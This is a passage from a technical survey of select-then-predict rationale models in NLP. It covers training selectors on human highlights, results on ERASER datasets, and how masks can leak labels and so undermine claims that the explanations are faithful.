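$TC$ measures how well a model learns to recognise highlighted tokens, which is the selector's task. $AR$ measures whether a classifier that reads the whole text improves when an extra loss steers its attention towards the highlights.

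Contextual impact did not correlate with $TC$. This is weak evidence, because $TC$ mostly reflects how much of the text is highlighted. In the grammar tasks, where highlights cover about 1% of the tokens, labelling every token as unmarked gives a score above 0.97, so $TC$ cannot rise far above 1. For BERT, contextual impact correlated at −0.49 with the improvement from attention supervision. Kamp and colleagues expected this direction, but with only six datasets the result could easily be chance (p = 0.33). For the other models the correlation was weak or absent.

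Attention supervision itself had mixed effects.

| Model | Tasks improved, of 14 | Consistently improved | $AR$, arguments on familiar topics | $AR$, arguments on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

BERT improved most at recognising arguments on topics that were not in its training data. Its F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, which nearly closed the gap with familiar topics. Kamp and colleagues point out that such classifiers tend to rely on topic-specific vocabulary, and highlights may have steered BERT towards wording that signals an argument on any topic. None of the other three models improved on new topics.

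Kamp and colleagues also compared the union and the intersection of HateXplain annotators' highlights. The union had a lower contextual impact for all four models, and attention supervision usually gave a larger relative improvement with it. They conclude that words only some annotators marked are worth keeping. However, the union marks more words, and longer highlights have an advantage on this score anyway. The relative improvements are also misleading. ModernBERT improved by a factor of 1.22 with the union and 1.14 with the intersection, but it started from 0.50 and 0.55 respectively, so the final scores were about 0.61 and 0.62. The starting scores come from classifiers that used no highlights, so the difference between them is probably due to random variation in training.

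When Kamp and colleagues compared individual texts, they found that the model was right more often when contextual impact was high, the reverse of what they expected. On arguments about new topics, BERT with attention supervision was right on 95% of the texts with the highest contextual impact and on 33% of those with the lowest. They take this as a sign that the score reflects how the context interacts with the highlight and is a poor measure of how informative the highlight is.

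Much of this pattern follows from the formula. With two classes, contextual impact can exceed 0.5 only if the model gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 when it sees the full text, which means its prediction is right. It can fall below −0.5 only if the prediction is wrong. Kamp and colleagues' plot for BERT has thresholds at exactly these values. The pattern therefore provides little information about the highlights, but it is a good reason not to use the score to judge individual highlights.

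### Tasks where highlights are enough

In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe a task where the assumption looks doubtful. Their classifiers use pathology reports to identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in. The reports average almost 600 words, of which specialists marked about 14. A classifier trained only on the marked words had an accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 88.1% for one trained on everything except those words and 88.5% for one trained on full reports.

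Metzner and colleagues tested all three classifiers on full reports, which put the first at a disadvantage because it was trained only on short fragments. The second result is harder to attribute to the test setup. Removing the specialists' evidence from the training reports made almost no difference, so the rest of each report must either repeat the same information or contain other words that go with the diagnosis. They also tried filtering the highlights by sufficiency before adding them to the training data as extra examples. A strict filter slightly helped one classifier and slightly hurt another.

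The assumption that a model can predict from the evidence people mark holds best when one passage in a long text answers a specific question, as in Evidence Inference. It also largely holds for FEVER, but a BERT classifier is already so accurate on that dataset that even perfect highlights could add little. MultiRC highlights improve a weak model such as BERT if the selector finds most of them, while a stronger model does better with the whole passage. In film reviews, the opinion recurs throughout the text. A model can predict accurately from the highlights in full-length reviews, but it can also do so from many other selections. In the short snippets of SST, the highlights leave out words that the model needs. The tests can't settle the question for e-SNLI because the way annotators marked the words reveals too much about the label.

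Whether a model can predict from the evidence people mark depends on the model as well as the task, so a developer has to test the model they will use. Carton, Rathore and Tan suggest comparing accuracy from highlights with accuracy from full text as a preliminary check on a dataset. A developer can do this before training any selector.

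## Training the selection mask on human highlights

A model may be able to predict from the evidence people highlight, but new texts come without highlights, so a selector has to find the evidence. Developers use human highlights to train the selector in the two ways introduced earlier. A pipeline trains the selector and the predictor separately, while joint training adds the highlight loss to the prediction loss.

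### Training the two modules separately

In the pipeline from *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials*, a recurrent network turns each sentence of a trial report into a vector, and a classifier estimates whether the sentence contains any evidence that doctors marked. A second network reads only the sentences the classifier selects and predicts the treatment's effect.

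This pipeline performed poorly, with a best F1 of 0.417 using neural networks, compared with 0.508 for a network that used attention over the whole article and 0.739 for one given the passages doctors had marked. A network given only the question scored 0.472, which was possible because some kinds of treatment tend to produce significant results. The selected sentences therefore seem to have lowered performance compared with using no article text.

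*Evidence Inference 2.0* kept the design but built both modules on a version of RoBERTa trained on scientific papers. Unmarked sentences far outnumber marked ones, so the selector trains on each marked sentence alongside a few random unmarked ones, with two to four working best. At test time, it scores every sentence in the article and passes only the highest-scoring one to the predictor.

This pipeline reached an F1 of 0.78, although its selector picked the right sentence only about two times in three. If the predictor is right about 85% of the time on marked evidence, it must be right a little under two thirds of the time on other sentences. Trial reports probably state their main findings more than once, so an unmarked sentence may still contain the answer.

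The selector also needs the question as input. F1 fell to 0.51 when neither module received the question, but a predictor without it reached 0.80 when given a marked sentence, so the question matters mainly for finding the evidence.

### Perfect evidence in training, imperfect evidence in use

A pipeline's predictor trains on one kind of input and then has to work with another. During training it minimises

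$$\sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\ f(x_i\odot h_i)\big)$$

where $x_i\odot h_i$ is the text that the annotator highlighted. At test time its input is $x\odot z$, the text that the selector kept. DeYoung and colleagues, whose pipeline trains its predictor this way, call it a type of "teacher forcing", a term for training a model on correct inputs in place of its own earlier outputs.

If every training example contains the complete evidence, the predictor can learn that a proposed answer is false whenever its number doesn't appear in the text. That rule works well on human highlights. But when the selector misses "she has five friends" in the birthday-party passage, the predictor rejects the correct answer, 5, and may do so with high confidence. A predictor trained on incomplete selections could have learned that a missing number is only weak evidence against an answer.

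*Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (Kumar, Vidyaratne et al., 2026) describes the same mismatch in a newer system. Given a passage that contradicts itself, the classifier names the type of contradiction, such as numerical or temporal. It trains on the correct pair of conflicting claims, but at test time it receives the pair found by an extractor with a token F1 of 0.679. The extracted claims gave only part of the benefit of the correct ones. Kumar and colleagues note that some of the shortfall may come from the change in inputs, and not only from the extractor's errors. The classifier also reads the full passage, which should reduce the effect of the mismatch. Language models wrote both the passages and the reference claims.

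One remedy, which Jain and colleagues use in FRESH, is to train the predictor on the selector's own output. When they added human highlights to the selector's training, label performance improved slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. They also added highlights to the training of Lei and colleagues' jointly trained model. That model improved considerably on Evidence Inference, though its results there still varied a lot between random seeds, and it did not improve on MultiRC.

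Another remedy is to change the inputs gradually. Li, Burns and Peng (2020), in *A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification*, train a model to check scientific claims against the abstracts of papers. The predictor starts with the sentences that people marked, and the training procedure replaces them with the selector's choices with probability

$$p=\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{current epoch}-1}{\text{total epochs}-1}\right)$$

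The probability is 0 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), about 0.71 halfway through training and 1 in the last epoch. *Abstract, Rationale, Stance* (2021), which describes another model for checking scientific claims, uses the same schedule.

Li and colleagues compared their jointly trained model with a pipeline. When both received the correct abstracts, joint training raised the F1 for labels from 0.766 to 0.798 but lowered the F1 for evidence sentences from 0.712 to 0.688. When the systems also had to find the abstracts, joint training raised the F1 for evidence sentences from 0.597 to 0.647 and the F1 for labels only from 0.640 to 0.651. They credit part of this to training on irrelevant abstracts. Their comparisons do not isolate the effect of the gradual schedule.

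Their model's hard selection is also weaker than it looks. BERT reads the entire abstract before selection, so the predictor's vectors for the selected sentences can already contain information from the dropped ones.

### What highlights added in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues compared a pipeline they call BERT-to-BERT with two versions of Lei and colleagues' model, one trained with highlights and one without. The table repeats the token F1 scores given earlier and adds the pipeline's results and the label scores. "Joint" means training on labels and highlights together. The label score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets.

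| Dataset | Token F1: labels alone | Token F1: joint | Token F1: pipeline | Label score: labels alone | Label score: joint | Label score: pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.733 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.145 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.860 |
| MultiRC | 0 | 0.456 | 0.412 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.633 |
| CoS-E | 0 | 0.331 | 0.519 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.344 |
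| FEVER | 0 | 0.234 | 0.812 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.877 |
| BoolQ | 0 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.544 |
| Evidence Inference | 0 | 0 | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.708 |

Training on human highlights greatly improved token F1 on e-SNLI and raised it from zero for three selectors, but it barely changed label scores. The largest improvement in label score was 0.014, on e-SNLI. On MultiRC, token F1 rose from 0 to 0.456, while the label score rose by 0.007. Label scores probably changed little because the predictor can get much of its score from the question or claim. On Evidence Inference, the joint model selected no evidence, yet its label score of 0.461 was close to the 0.472 that a different network reached from the question alone.

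Movie Reviews is the only dataset where highlights lowered token F1, and the training highlights may be the cause. They cover about 9% of the text, while the comprehensive highlights in the test set cover about 31%. A selector that learned to keep 9% of a review could reach a token F1 of at most 0.46 on this test set, even if every word it kept was correct.

Joint training had a higher label score than the pipeline on all four datasets where both used BERT. The pipeline seems far better on the last three datasets, but the comparison is unfair because the pipeline used BERT (or a scientific version of it) while the joint model used GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors. Running BERT on those datasets would have taken too much compute.

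The difference is largest on e-SNLI, where the joint model scored 0.917 and the pipeline 0.733 even though their selectors matched the highlights about equally well. DeYoung and colleagues note that the pipeline selected individual tokens on e-SNLI and CoS-E, so their suggestion that it suffers from having to select whole sentences can't explain this result.

The mismatch between training and test inputs is a more likely explanation. The position of e-SNLI's highlights can reveal the label, and the pipeline's predictor probably learned to use that clue. The clue becomes unreliable at test time because the selector chooses words without access to the label. In joint training, the predictor learns from the selector's masks, so it isn't trained to depend on a pattern that appears only in human ones.

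### Four changes to joint training

Carton and colleagues proposed four changes so that highlights would improve the predicted labels as well as the rationales. They argued that the ordinary highlight loss is badly suited to this because it treats every token and every highlight as equally useful. They had found that leaving out highlighted tokens harms a classifier much more than adding unmarked ones, and that some complete highlights lead it to the wrong answer.

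**Heavier weight on marked tokens.** The first change makes it more costly to miss a highlighted token than to add an unmarked one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(y,\hat y)+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(1+\lambda_1 h_t)\,\ell(h_t,z_t)$$

With $\lambda_1=4$, an error on a highlighted token counts five times as much as the same error on an unhighlighted one. If the selector gives the highlighted token "five" a value of 0.1, the weighting raises its loss from 2.3 to 11.5. In MultiRC, unhighlighted tokens outnumber highlighted ones by about 5.5 to 1, so this weight roughly balances the two groups.

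The weight also changes how sure the selector has to be before it keeps a token. Suppose a token has a probability $p$ of being in the highlight and marked tokens have weight $w$. Ignoring the prediction loss, the expected loss is lowest at

$$z=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

Compared with equal weights, a weight of 5 lowers the value of $p$ at which $z$ passes 0.5 from one half to one sixth, so the selector keeps many more doubtful tokens.

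**Whole-sentence selection.** The second change is the sentence-level mask mentioned earlier, based on the average token score:

$$\bar u_s=\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t\in s}u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the score of token $t$ before the selector turns it into a mask value, and a positive score favours keeping the token. If the five tokens of "she has five friends." score −1, −1, 4, 1 and −0.5, the average is 0.5, so the predictor receives the whole sentence. If the selector decided on each token separately, the predictor would receive only "five friends". Sentence-level averaging does not apply to e-SNLI, where annotators marked single words.

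**Importance embeddings.** Normally, the predictor's input for token $t$ is a mixture of the word's vector $e_t$ and BERT's vector for a hidden word:

$$z_t\,e_t+(1-z_t)\,e_{\text{hidden}}$$

The third change leaves every word visible and adds a tag:

$$e_t+z_t\,e_{\text{important}}+(1-z_t)\,e_{\text{unimportant}}$$

The two tag vectors are learned during training. If the selector wrongly labels a word such as "five" as unimportant, the predictor still receives it. Tagged text looks very different from BERT's usual input, so Carton and colleagues first had to train the predictor on inputs tagged according to the human highlights.

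**Supervision only from useful highlights.** The fourth change ignores a highlight if the predictor gets the label wrong from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(y,\hat y)+\mathbb{1}\big[f(x\odot h)=y\big]\,\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ell(h_t,z_t)$$

For each training batch, the predictor first gets only the human highlights as input. If its answer for an example is correct, the selector learns from that example's highlights as usual. Otherwise, the highlight loss for that example is zero.

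### The search over 72 models

Carton and colleagues tried almost every combination of these changes. They used three weights for marked tokens (1, 3 and 5) and three for the highlight loss as a whole, and switched each of the other changes on or off. This gave 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER, and 36 for e-SNLI because whole-sentence selection did not apply there.

| Dataset | Accuracy: BERT on full text | Accuracy: labels alone | Accuracy: ordinary supervision | Accuracy: best model | Token F1: ordinary supervision | Token F1: best model |
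|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 71.2% | 0.465 | 0.571 |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 91.5% | 0.684 | 0.812 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 0.587 | 0.596 |

Compared with training on labels alone, ordinary supervision improved accuracy on FEVER but slightly reduced it on the other two datasets. The best models beat BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and 0.4 on e-SNLI, but only the first two differences were statistically significant. These figures may slightly overstate the benefit of the new methods, because their best model was chosen from 72 and the ordinary supervised model from only three, and choosing from more models makes a high score by chance more likely.

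The best MultiRC model used a weight of 5, whole sentences and importance embeddings. Its recall was 78.4%, compared with 52.9% for ordinary supervision, and its precision rose slightly, from 41.5% to 44.9%. On FEVER, the best model used whole sentences and importance embeddings but kept equal weights. Most of its improvement came from precision, which rose from 61.7% to 83.5%. Selecting whole sentences removes stray tokens, and Carton and colleagues think this was the main reason predictions improved. The best e-SNLI model used a weight of 3 and importance embeddings.

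A regression over all the models gives somewhat different results from a comparison of the best models alone. Heavier weights on marked tokens had the most consistently positive effect, although it was not significant on e-SNLI. Whole-sentence selection was associated with 1.5 points of extra accuracy on MultiRC but made almost no difference on FEVER. Importance embeddings added about 1.2 points on MultiRC and 0.6 on FEVER. On e-SNLI they lowered accuracy by about one point on average, even though the best model used them.

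Better selection could not have raised accuracy much on FEVER. When the best model's predictor received the human highlights instead of its selector's choices, its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points, to 91.6%. On MultiRC, the same replacement raised accuracy from 71.2% to 74.5%, so some of the remaining errors there come from the selector.

One FEVER example has errors of both kinds. The claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The passage refutes this by stating that the company belongs to Wanda Group, a Chinese conglomerate, but the human highlight omits that statement. The best model's selector included it, which token F1 counts as a mistake even though it was the selector's most useful choice in this example. The predictor still labeled the claim as supported.

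### Why ignoring unhelpful highlights failed

None of the best models used the fourth change. It had no significant effect on accuracy on MultiRC and reduced it on the other two datasets. To find out why, Carton and colleagues separated the examples where the human highlight led the predictor to the correct label from those where it did not. Token F1 fell in both groups. If the method had worked, it would have risen in the first group and stayed level or fallen in the second.

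| Dataset | Useful highlights: all used in training | Useful highlights: only useful ones used | Other highlights: all used in training | Other highlights: only useful ones used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.593 | 0.562 | 0.572 | 0.541 |
| FEVER | 0.790 | 0.612 | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| e-SNLI | 0.612 | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.449 |

Carton and colleagues suggest that the selector had too little data left to learn from. That doesn't seem enough to explain the FEVER result. A predictor gets about 90% of FEVER labels right from the highlights, so the method should discard only about a tenth of the highlights. Yet token F1 fell by 0.178 on the useful ones.

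Based on the formula, another possible cause is that when the method ignores a highlight, it removes the highlight loss for that example without restoring the size penalty. Nothing then discourages the selector from keeping the whole text, and this behavior can spread to other examples. The precision and recall on FEVER fit this explanation. The best model with the fourth change had 88.6% recall and 41.4% precision, while the best model without it had 79.1% recall and 83.5% precision. Restoring the size penalty for examples whose highlights are ignored would be a simple way to test this.

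The two models can differ in settings other than the fourth change, so the comparison does not isolate that change's effect. On MultiRC, for instance, the best model with the fourth change hid the unselected text, while the best model without it used importance embeddings.

### Tagging text or hiding it

The best model on all three datasets used importance embeddings, so its predictor read the full text. It is therefore not strictly a select-then-predict model, and its predictions are no longer guaranteed to rest only on the selected words. Carton and colleagues acknowledge this as an important drawback.

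The higher accuracy mostly did not depend on importance embeddings. Without them, the best MultiRC model reached 71.0%, 0.2 points below the best model overall, and the best FEVER model reached 91.4%, 0.1 points below. Their precision and recall imply that the MultiRC selector kept roughly a third of the text and the FEVER selector roughly 15%. On these datasets, a developer can therefore hide the rest of the text from the predictor and still beat a BERT classifier that reads everything.

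On e-SNLI, the best model without importance embeddings reached 89.9% accuracy, but its rationales had 100% recall and only 20.2% precision. It apparently kept almost every word, so in practice it was an ordinary classifier. The sentences are so short that dropping words may remove context the predictor needs.

### Newer encoders

Recent systems that learn from marked evidence also tend to give the predictor the whole text. *UltraBERT-JEV* (Mohapatra, 2026) fine-tunes a 380-million-parameter encoder to choose among fixed options, such as whether a set of paragraphs contains enough information to answer a question. An extra output, trained partly on human-marked evidence, predicts which sentences support the answer. It ranks the annotated sentences higher than do two methods that attribute a model's output to parts of its input. But the model uses the full document to choose an option and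 predicts the evidence in parallel. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction* (2021) similarly uses one shared encoder with separate outputs for the label and the evidence.

In *Less Is Moral* (2026), which presents a system for detecting moral values in text, a selector trains on human highlights with cross-entropy and a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens. The system then mixes the selector's weights with the encoder's ordinary attention:

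$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{base}}+\alpha\,a^{\text{rat}}$$

Training sets the value of $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, a token that the selector gives no weight still keeps 30% of its ordinary attention weight, so the selector shifts the classifier's attention without fully masking any token.

Newer encoders seem capable of good selection. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) tested systems that extract evidence from research papers in response to a question. A selector built on ModernBERT reached a word-level F1 of 0.536 on 100 manually annotated passages, compared with 0.487 for the best large language model, which has at least a thousand times as many parameters. The language models often found more of the evidence but also selected text from irrelevant passages. Of the 100 passages, 53 contained no evidence; the ModernBERT selector selected nothing in 60, while one language model selected nothing in only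 35. The ModernBERT system has no predictor, so the test does not show whether better selection would improve the labels.

Recent methods that hide text from the predictor often train the selector without human highlights. Dai and Goebel train a selector and predictor to imitate a teacher model, and *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* treats the correct rationale as unknown during training.

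## What a taught mask does and does not show about a prediction

The case for calling select-then-predict models faithful by construction has three steps:

1. The predictor reads only the selected tokens.
2. Unselected tokens therefore cannot affect its output directly.
3. So the selected tokens are the reason for the output.

Jain and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can present the selected snippet as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other text. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the second step "certification of exclusion" and makes the stronger claim that it guarantees unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction.

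A dropped word can't affect the prediction directly, but it can do so indirectly, by changing the mask. The output is $f(x\odot g(x))$, where the selector $g$ takes the full text $x$ and the predictor $f$ gets only the tokens that the mask keeps. If someone changes a dropped word and keeps the mask fixed, the output can't change. But if the selector runs again, the new word may change the mask, and a different mask may change the output. So we can't conclude from the mask alone that the selected tokens are the reason for the prediction.

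Training the selector on human highlights makes the selected words look more like a reason for the prediction, but it doesn't show that they are the reason. It can also teach the selector to reveal the label through the words it selects.

### The selector has read the whole text

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives the simple example of a selector that keeps only the first word of a text when the label is 0 and only the last word when it is 1. The predictor can then be perfectly accurate by checking which position was kept, whatever the word is.

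Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, then the best solution under a size penalty keeps at most one feature. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits, one jointly trained model kept a single pixel per image and classified 96.0% of the images correctly. A separate evaluator that had not trained on that selector's masks was 11.4% accurate on the same pixels, which is about chance for ten digits.

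A highlight loss discourages codes this crude, because a selector that keeps only one token matches the annotators' highlights poorly. The loss does little to prevent subtler codes. The average MultiRC highlight has 52 tokens, and a selector that reproduced it except for one missing token would have a token F1 of 0.99. If the selector dropped that token only when the answer was false, the mask would reveal the label.

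In e-SNLI, the placement of the annotators' marks can reveal the label. Under the marking rules described earlier, a highlight with words only in the hypothesis must belong to a neutral pair. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis says that a young mother is playing with her daughter. Suppose the annotator marks "mother" and "daughter". Those words alone don't show that the pair is neutral, since a premise about a mother and daughter would support them. The label follows from the lack of marks in the premise, and would still follow if the marked words were "truck" and "orange". If the three labels are equally common, a predictor that knows only which sentences contain marks can be right on every neutral pair and at least half of the others, or at least two thirds of all pairs.

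A selector that learns to imitate these masks has to guess the label first. Leaving the prediction loss aside, cross-entropy is lowest when the selector's value for a token equals the probability that an annotator marked it. For a token in the premise, that is

$$z_t = \big(1-P(\text{neutral}\mid x)\big)\,P(h_t=1\mid x,\ \text{not neutral})$$

because nobody could mark the premise of a neutral pair. Suppose annotators would mark the word "holds" 90% of the time if the pair were not neutral. If the two sentences make neutral only 5% likely, the best value for "holds" is about 0.86. If they make it 90% likely, the best value is 0.09. The highlight loss has in effect turned the selector into a detector of neutral pairs, even in a pipeline where it never trains on a label. Guessing the label doesn't take much understanding either. Camburu and colleagues cite a result that a model reading only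 the hypothesis gets 67% of the labels right, helped by words such as "nobody", which appear mostly in contradictions.

### What counts as a leak

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, use "leakage" more broadly, for any explanation that lets an observer work out the model's output without seeing the input. They studied written explanations, not masks. Using a language model as the observer, they estimated that human explanations leak the label about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, and a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. Their method measures how much explanations help the observer, separately for those that leak and those that don't, then averages the two results.

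With a mask, the trouble is information carried by the choice of words and not by the words. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, make this exact. Let $v$ be a set of positions and $a$ the words found there. A selector is "encoding" if, for selections that actually occur,

$$P(y\mid x_v=a,\ \text{selector chose } v)\ \neq\ P(y\mid x_v=a)$$

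In the film review from earlier, "Iran" decided the label, but the selector passed on "disappointed". Suppose 70% of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, because others say "not disappointed". If the selector passes the word on mainly when it has found a sign of a negative review elsewhere in the text, perhaps 95% of the reviews where it does so are negative. The predictor then learns to treat "disappointed" as much stronger evidence of a negative review than it is, and the extra confidence comes from text that the reader of the rationale never sees.

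Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. They imagine another that reduces a long, mixed review of a book holder to the word "nice". From that word, the predictor can hardly predict anything but a positive label. A customer cannot tell whether the holder's sturdiness affected the decision, because the selector may have used that information to choose the word.

They also tested how much real masks reveal about the model's decision by having a classifier predict it from the ones and zeros alone. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

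| Dataset | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues' selector | Bastings and colleagues' selector | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review snippets) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

Most of the masks carry some information, but this doesn't prove that any predictor used it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. If a model favours one label, its predictions are also easier to guess than the random baseline implies. Masks can also differ between labels simply because the texts do, for instance if angry reviewers complain at greater length. These methods don't need human highlights, and a selector taught on e-SNLI would probably reveal more.

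### One cue among many selected words

Even without a leak, a predictor may not use all the words it receives. Suppose the selector keeps the sentence "This sequel is slow and badly acted", and an annotator marked the same words, so token F1 is 1. But the predictor has learned that sequels get bad reviews, and it outputs "negative" because of "sequel". It would do the same for "This sequel is quick and beautifully acted". A reader of the rationale would naturally assume that the criticism decided the label.

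Nothing in the supervised objective discourages the predictor from using only some of the words selected for it. The highlight loss compares the mask with the annotator's marks and doesn't involve the predictor, so the annotations affect the predictor only by changing which words it receives. Long highlights give it more words that it can ignore. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* describes the film-review highlights as "over-complete", meaning that they contain several phrases, each highly predictive on its own. A predictor could use one phrase and ignore the others with little loss of accuracy.

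The same paper added a comma or a full stop to the first sentence of beer reviews, so that the punctuation mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The model had to rate the beer's aroma, but the first sentence usually describes its appearance. At 80%, a basic selector trained on labels alone picked the first sentence in 99.9% of test reviews, and its token F1 was 0.034. Accuracy was still 83.3%, compared with 84.7% at the 70% setting, where the selector mostly found the right sentence. A reader would see a sentence about colour and foam and could not tell from it that the punctuation mattered. Training on highlights would probably have kept this selector away from the wrong sentence, but it would not stop a predictor from relying on a comma inside the right one.

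Changing words inside the rationale can reveal that a prediction depends on an incidental word. If replacing "sequel" with "film" flips the label but replacing "badly" with "beautifully" doesn't, the prediction depended on "sequel" rather than on the criticism.

### Evidence left outside the mask

The rationale is sufficient for the predictor's output in a trivial sense, because the predictor had nothing else. This says nothing about comprehensiveness. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* treats the two as separate conditions. With $R$ for the selected text, $R^c$ for the rest and $H$ for the remaining uncertainty about the label, they are

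$$p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X),\qquad H(Y\mid R^c)\ \ge\ H(Y\mid R)+h$$

where $h$ is a margin. The selector that keeps the first or last word meets the sufficiency condition but fails the other one, because all the real evidence is still in the dropped text.

To enforce comprehensiveness, the paper adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the dropped words. The penalty on the selector is $\max(L_p-L_c+h,\,0)$, where $L_p$ is the predictor's loss, $L_c$ is the third network's loss, and $h$ is a margin. If $L_p$ is 0.2, $L_c$ is 0.3, and $h$ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.4. Once the selector removes enough evidence from the dropped text to raise $L_c$ to 0.8, the penalty is 0.

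This penalty can conflict with the highlight loss when highlights are incomplete. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to mark everything, so on their film reviews the highlight loss would train the selector to drop phrases that the penalty trains it to keep.

Even when the unselected part of an input reveals nothing about the label, the selection may not be the whole reason for the prediction. Puli and colleagues give an example with three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label usually equals $a$ if $c$ is 1, and usually equals $b$ if $c$ is 0. A selector reads $c$ and selects whichever of $a$ and $b$ is relevant. The two unselected flips reveal nothing about the label, but the rationale doesn't show the reader that $c$ played a part. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for heart injury can determine whether a heart scan or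 a chest X-ray is the better guide to the risk of death. A rationale that shows only the scan leaves out the blood result that made the scan relevant.

### Masks that let other words through

The argument for faithfulness assumes that the mask hides the unselected text. During training, Carton and colleagues blend each word's vector with the vector for a hidden word, so a token with a mask value of 0.1 still contributes a tenth of its own vector. Because the hidden-word vector is the same everywhere, a network could in principle work out which word was blended in. Rounding the mask to ones and zeros at test time prevents this, but it also gives the predictor inputs unlike those it trained on. The argument fails for importance embeddings because they leave every word visible.

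*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* uses soft weights only during training. One predictor reads the whole text with soft weights and guides the selector, a second reads only the hard selection, and an extra loss keeps their outputs close. The developer then discards the soft predictor. On the beer reviews with the strongest planted cue, this method raised token F1 from 0.034 to 0.532.

### Keeping the label out of the training masks

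Jethani and colleagues stop the predictor from learning a code by training it on random masks. They flip a coin to decide whether to keep each feature, so the mask is independent of the text and the label. The predictor learns to predict as well as it can from any subset, and the selector learns to find small subsets that let the predictor do well. On the handwritten digits, this model's accuracy was 93.8%, and the separate evaluator still reached 86.7% from its selections. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays. This method's average rank was 1.08, and the next best was 2.29.

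Training the two modules separately does not by itself prevent a leak. FRESH trains them separately, but its predictor trains on the selector's output and can learn any pattern in it. A pipeline predictor trained on human highlights can learn the annotators' patterns in the same way. *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) separates the modules with a genetic search, but its target is interlocking, which occurs when one module's behavior traps the other in a poor solution and can happen without any leak.

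Training the predictor on random masks also does not remove the dominant selector. The selector's choice of "disappointed" no longer makes the predictor give that word extra weight, but the selector can still choose it because of "Iran". Puli and colleagues prove that when the selection must be short, an encoding selection can get the best possible score from an evaluator trained on random masks. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adds that a separately trained selector may still give unfaithful explanations for inputs unlike its training data.

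Another option is to make the selection independent of the label. A selector that always keeps the same positions cannot encode anything, as Puli and colleagues note, but it would be useless for most texts. Careful annotation can come closer to a selection that is both useful and independent of the label. In MultiRC, every answer option for a question has the same evidence sentences, so the highlight can't reveal whether a proposed answer is true. A selector that read the passage and the question, but not the proposed answer, could learn from those highlights without having to predict the label. As noted earlier, though, shared evidence may omit the sentence that best refutes a particular wrong answer.

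### Predict, select, verify

Jacovi and Goldberg think the deeper problem is how people interpret a highlight. People explain behaviour, including a model's, by attributing intentions. They may take a highlight as a summary, chosen before the decision to contain what the decision needs, or as evidence, chosen after the decision to support it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that select-then-predict guarantees neither reading. It looks like summarising, but nothing in the design prevents the selector from guessing the label before it chooses the highlight, in which case it is not summarising.

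Their alternative, predict-select-verify, commits to the evidence reading:

1. The predictor reads the full text and outputs a label.
2. The selector proposes a highlight to support that label.
3. The predictor reads the highlight alone. The highlight is acceptable only if the label stays the same.

The predictor makes its decision from the full text, so the selector can't influence the decision and the highlight can't reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg also train the predictor on randomly highlighted texts to prepare it for short inputs.

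In the Iran example, the predictor reads the whole review and outputs "negative". A selector trained on human highlights proposes "disappointed". If the predictor also outputs "negative" from that word alone, the highlight passes the check. The user can then conclude that the word is enough for this label, but not that it caused the decision, which came from "Iran". If the selector had proposed "Interesting movie", the predictor would probably have output "positive" and the highlight would have failed. The check is therefore useful when the predictor is wrong, because a selector trained on evidence for correct labels may then pick words that support a different label.

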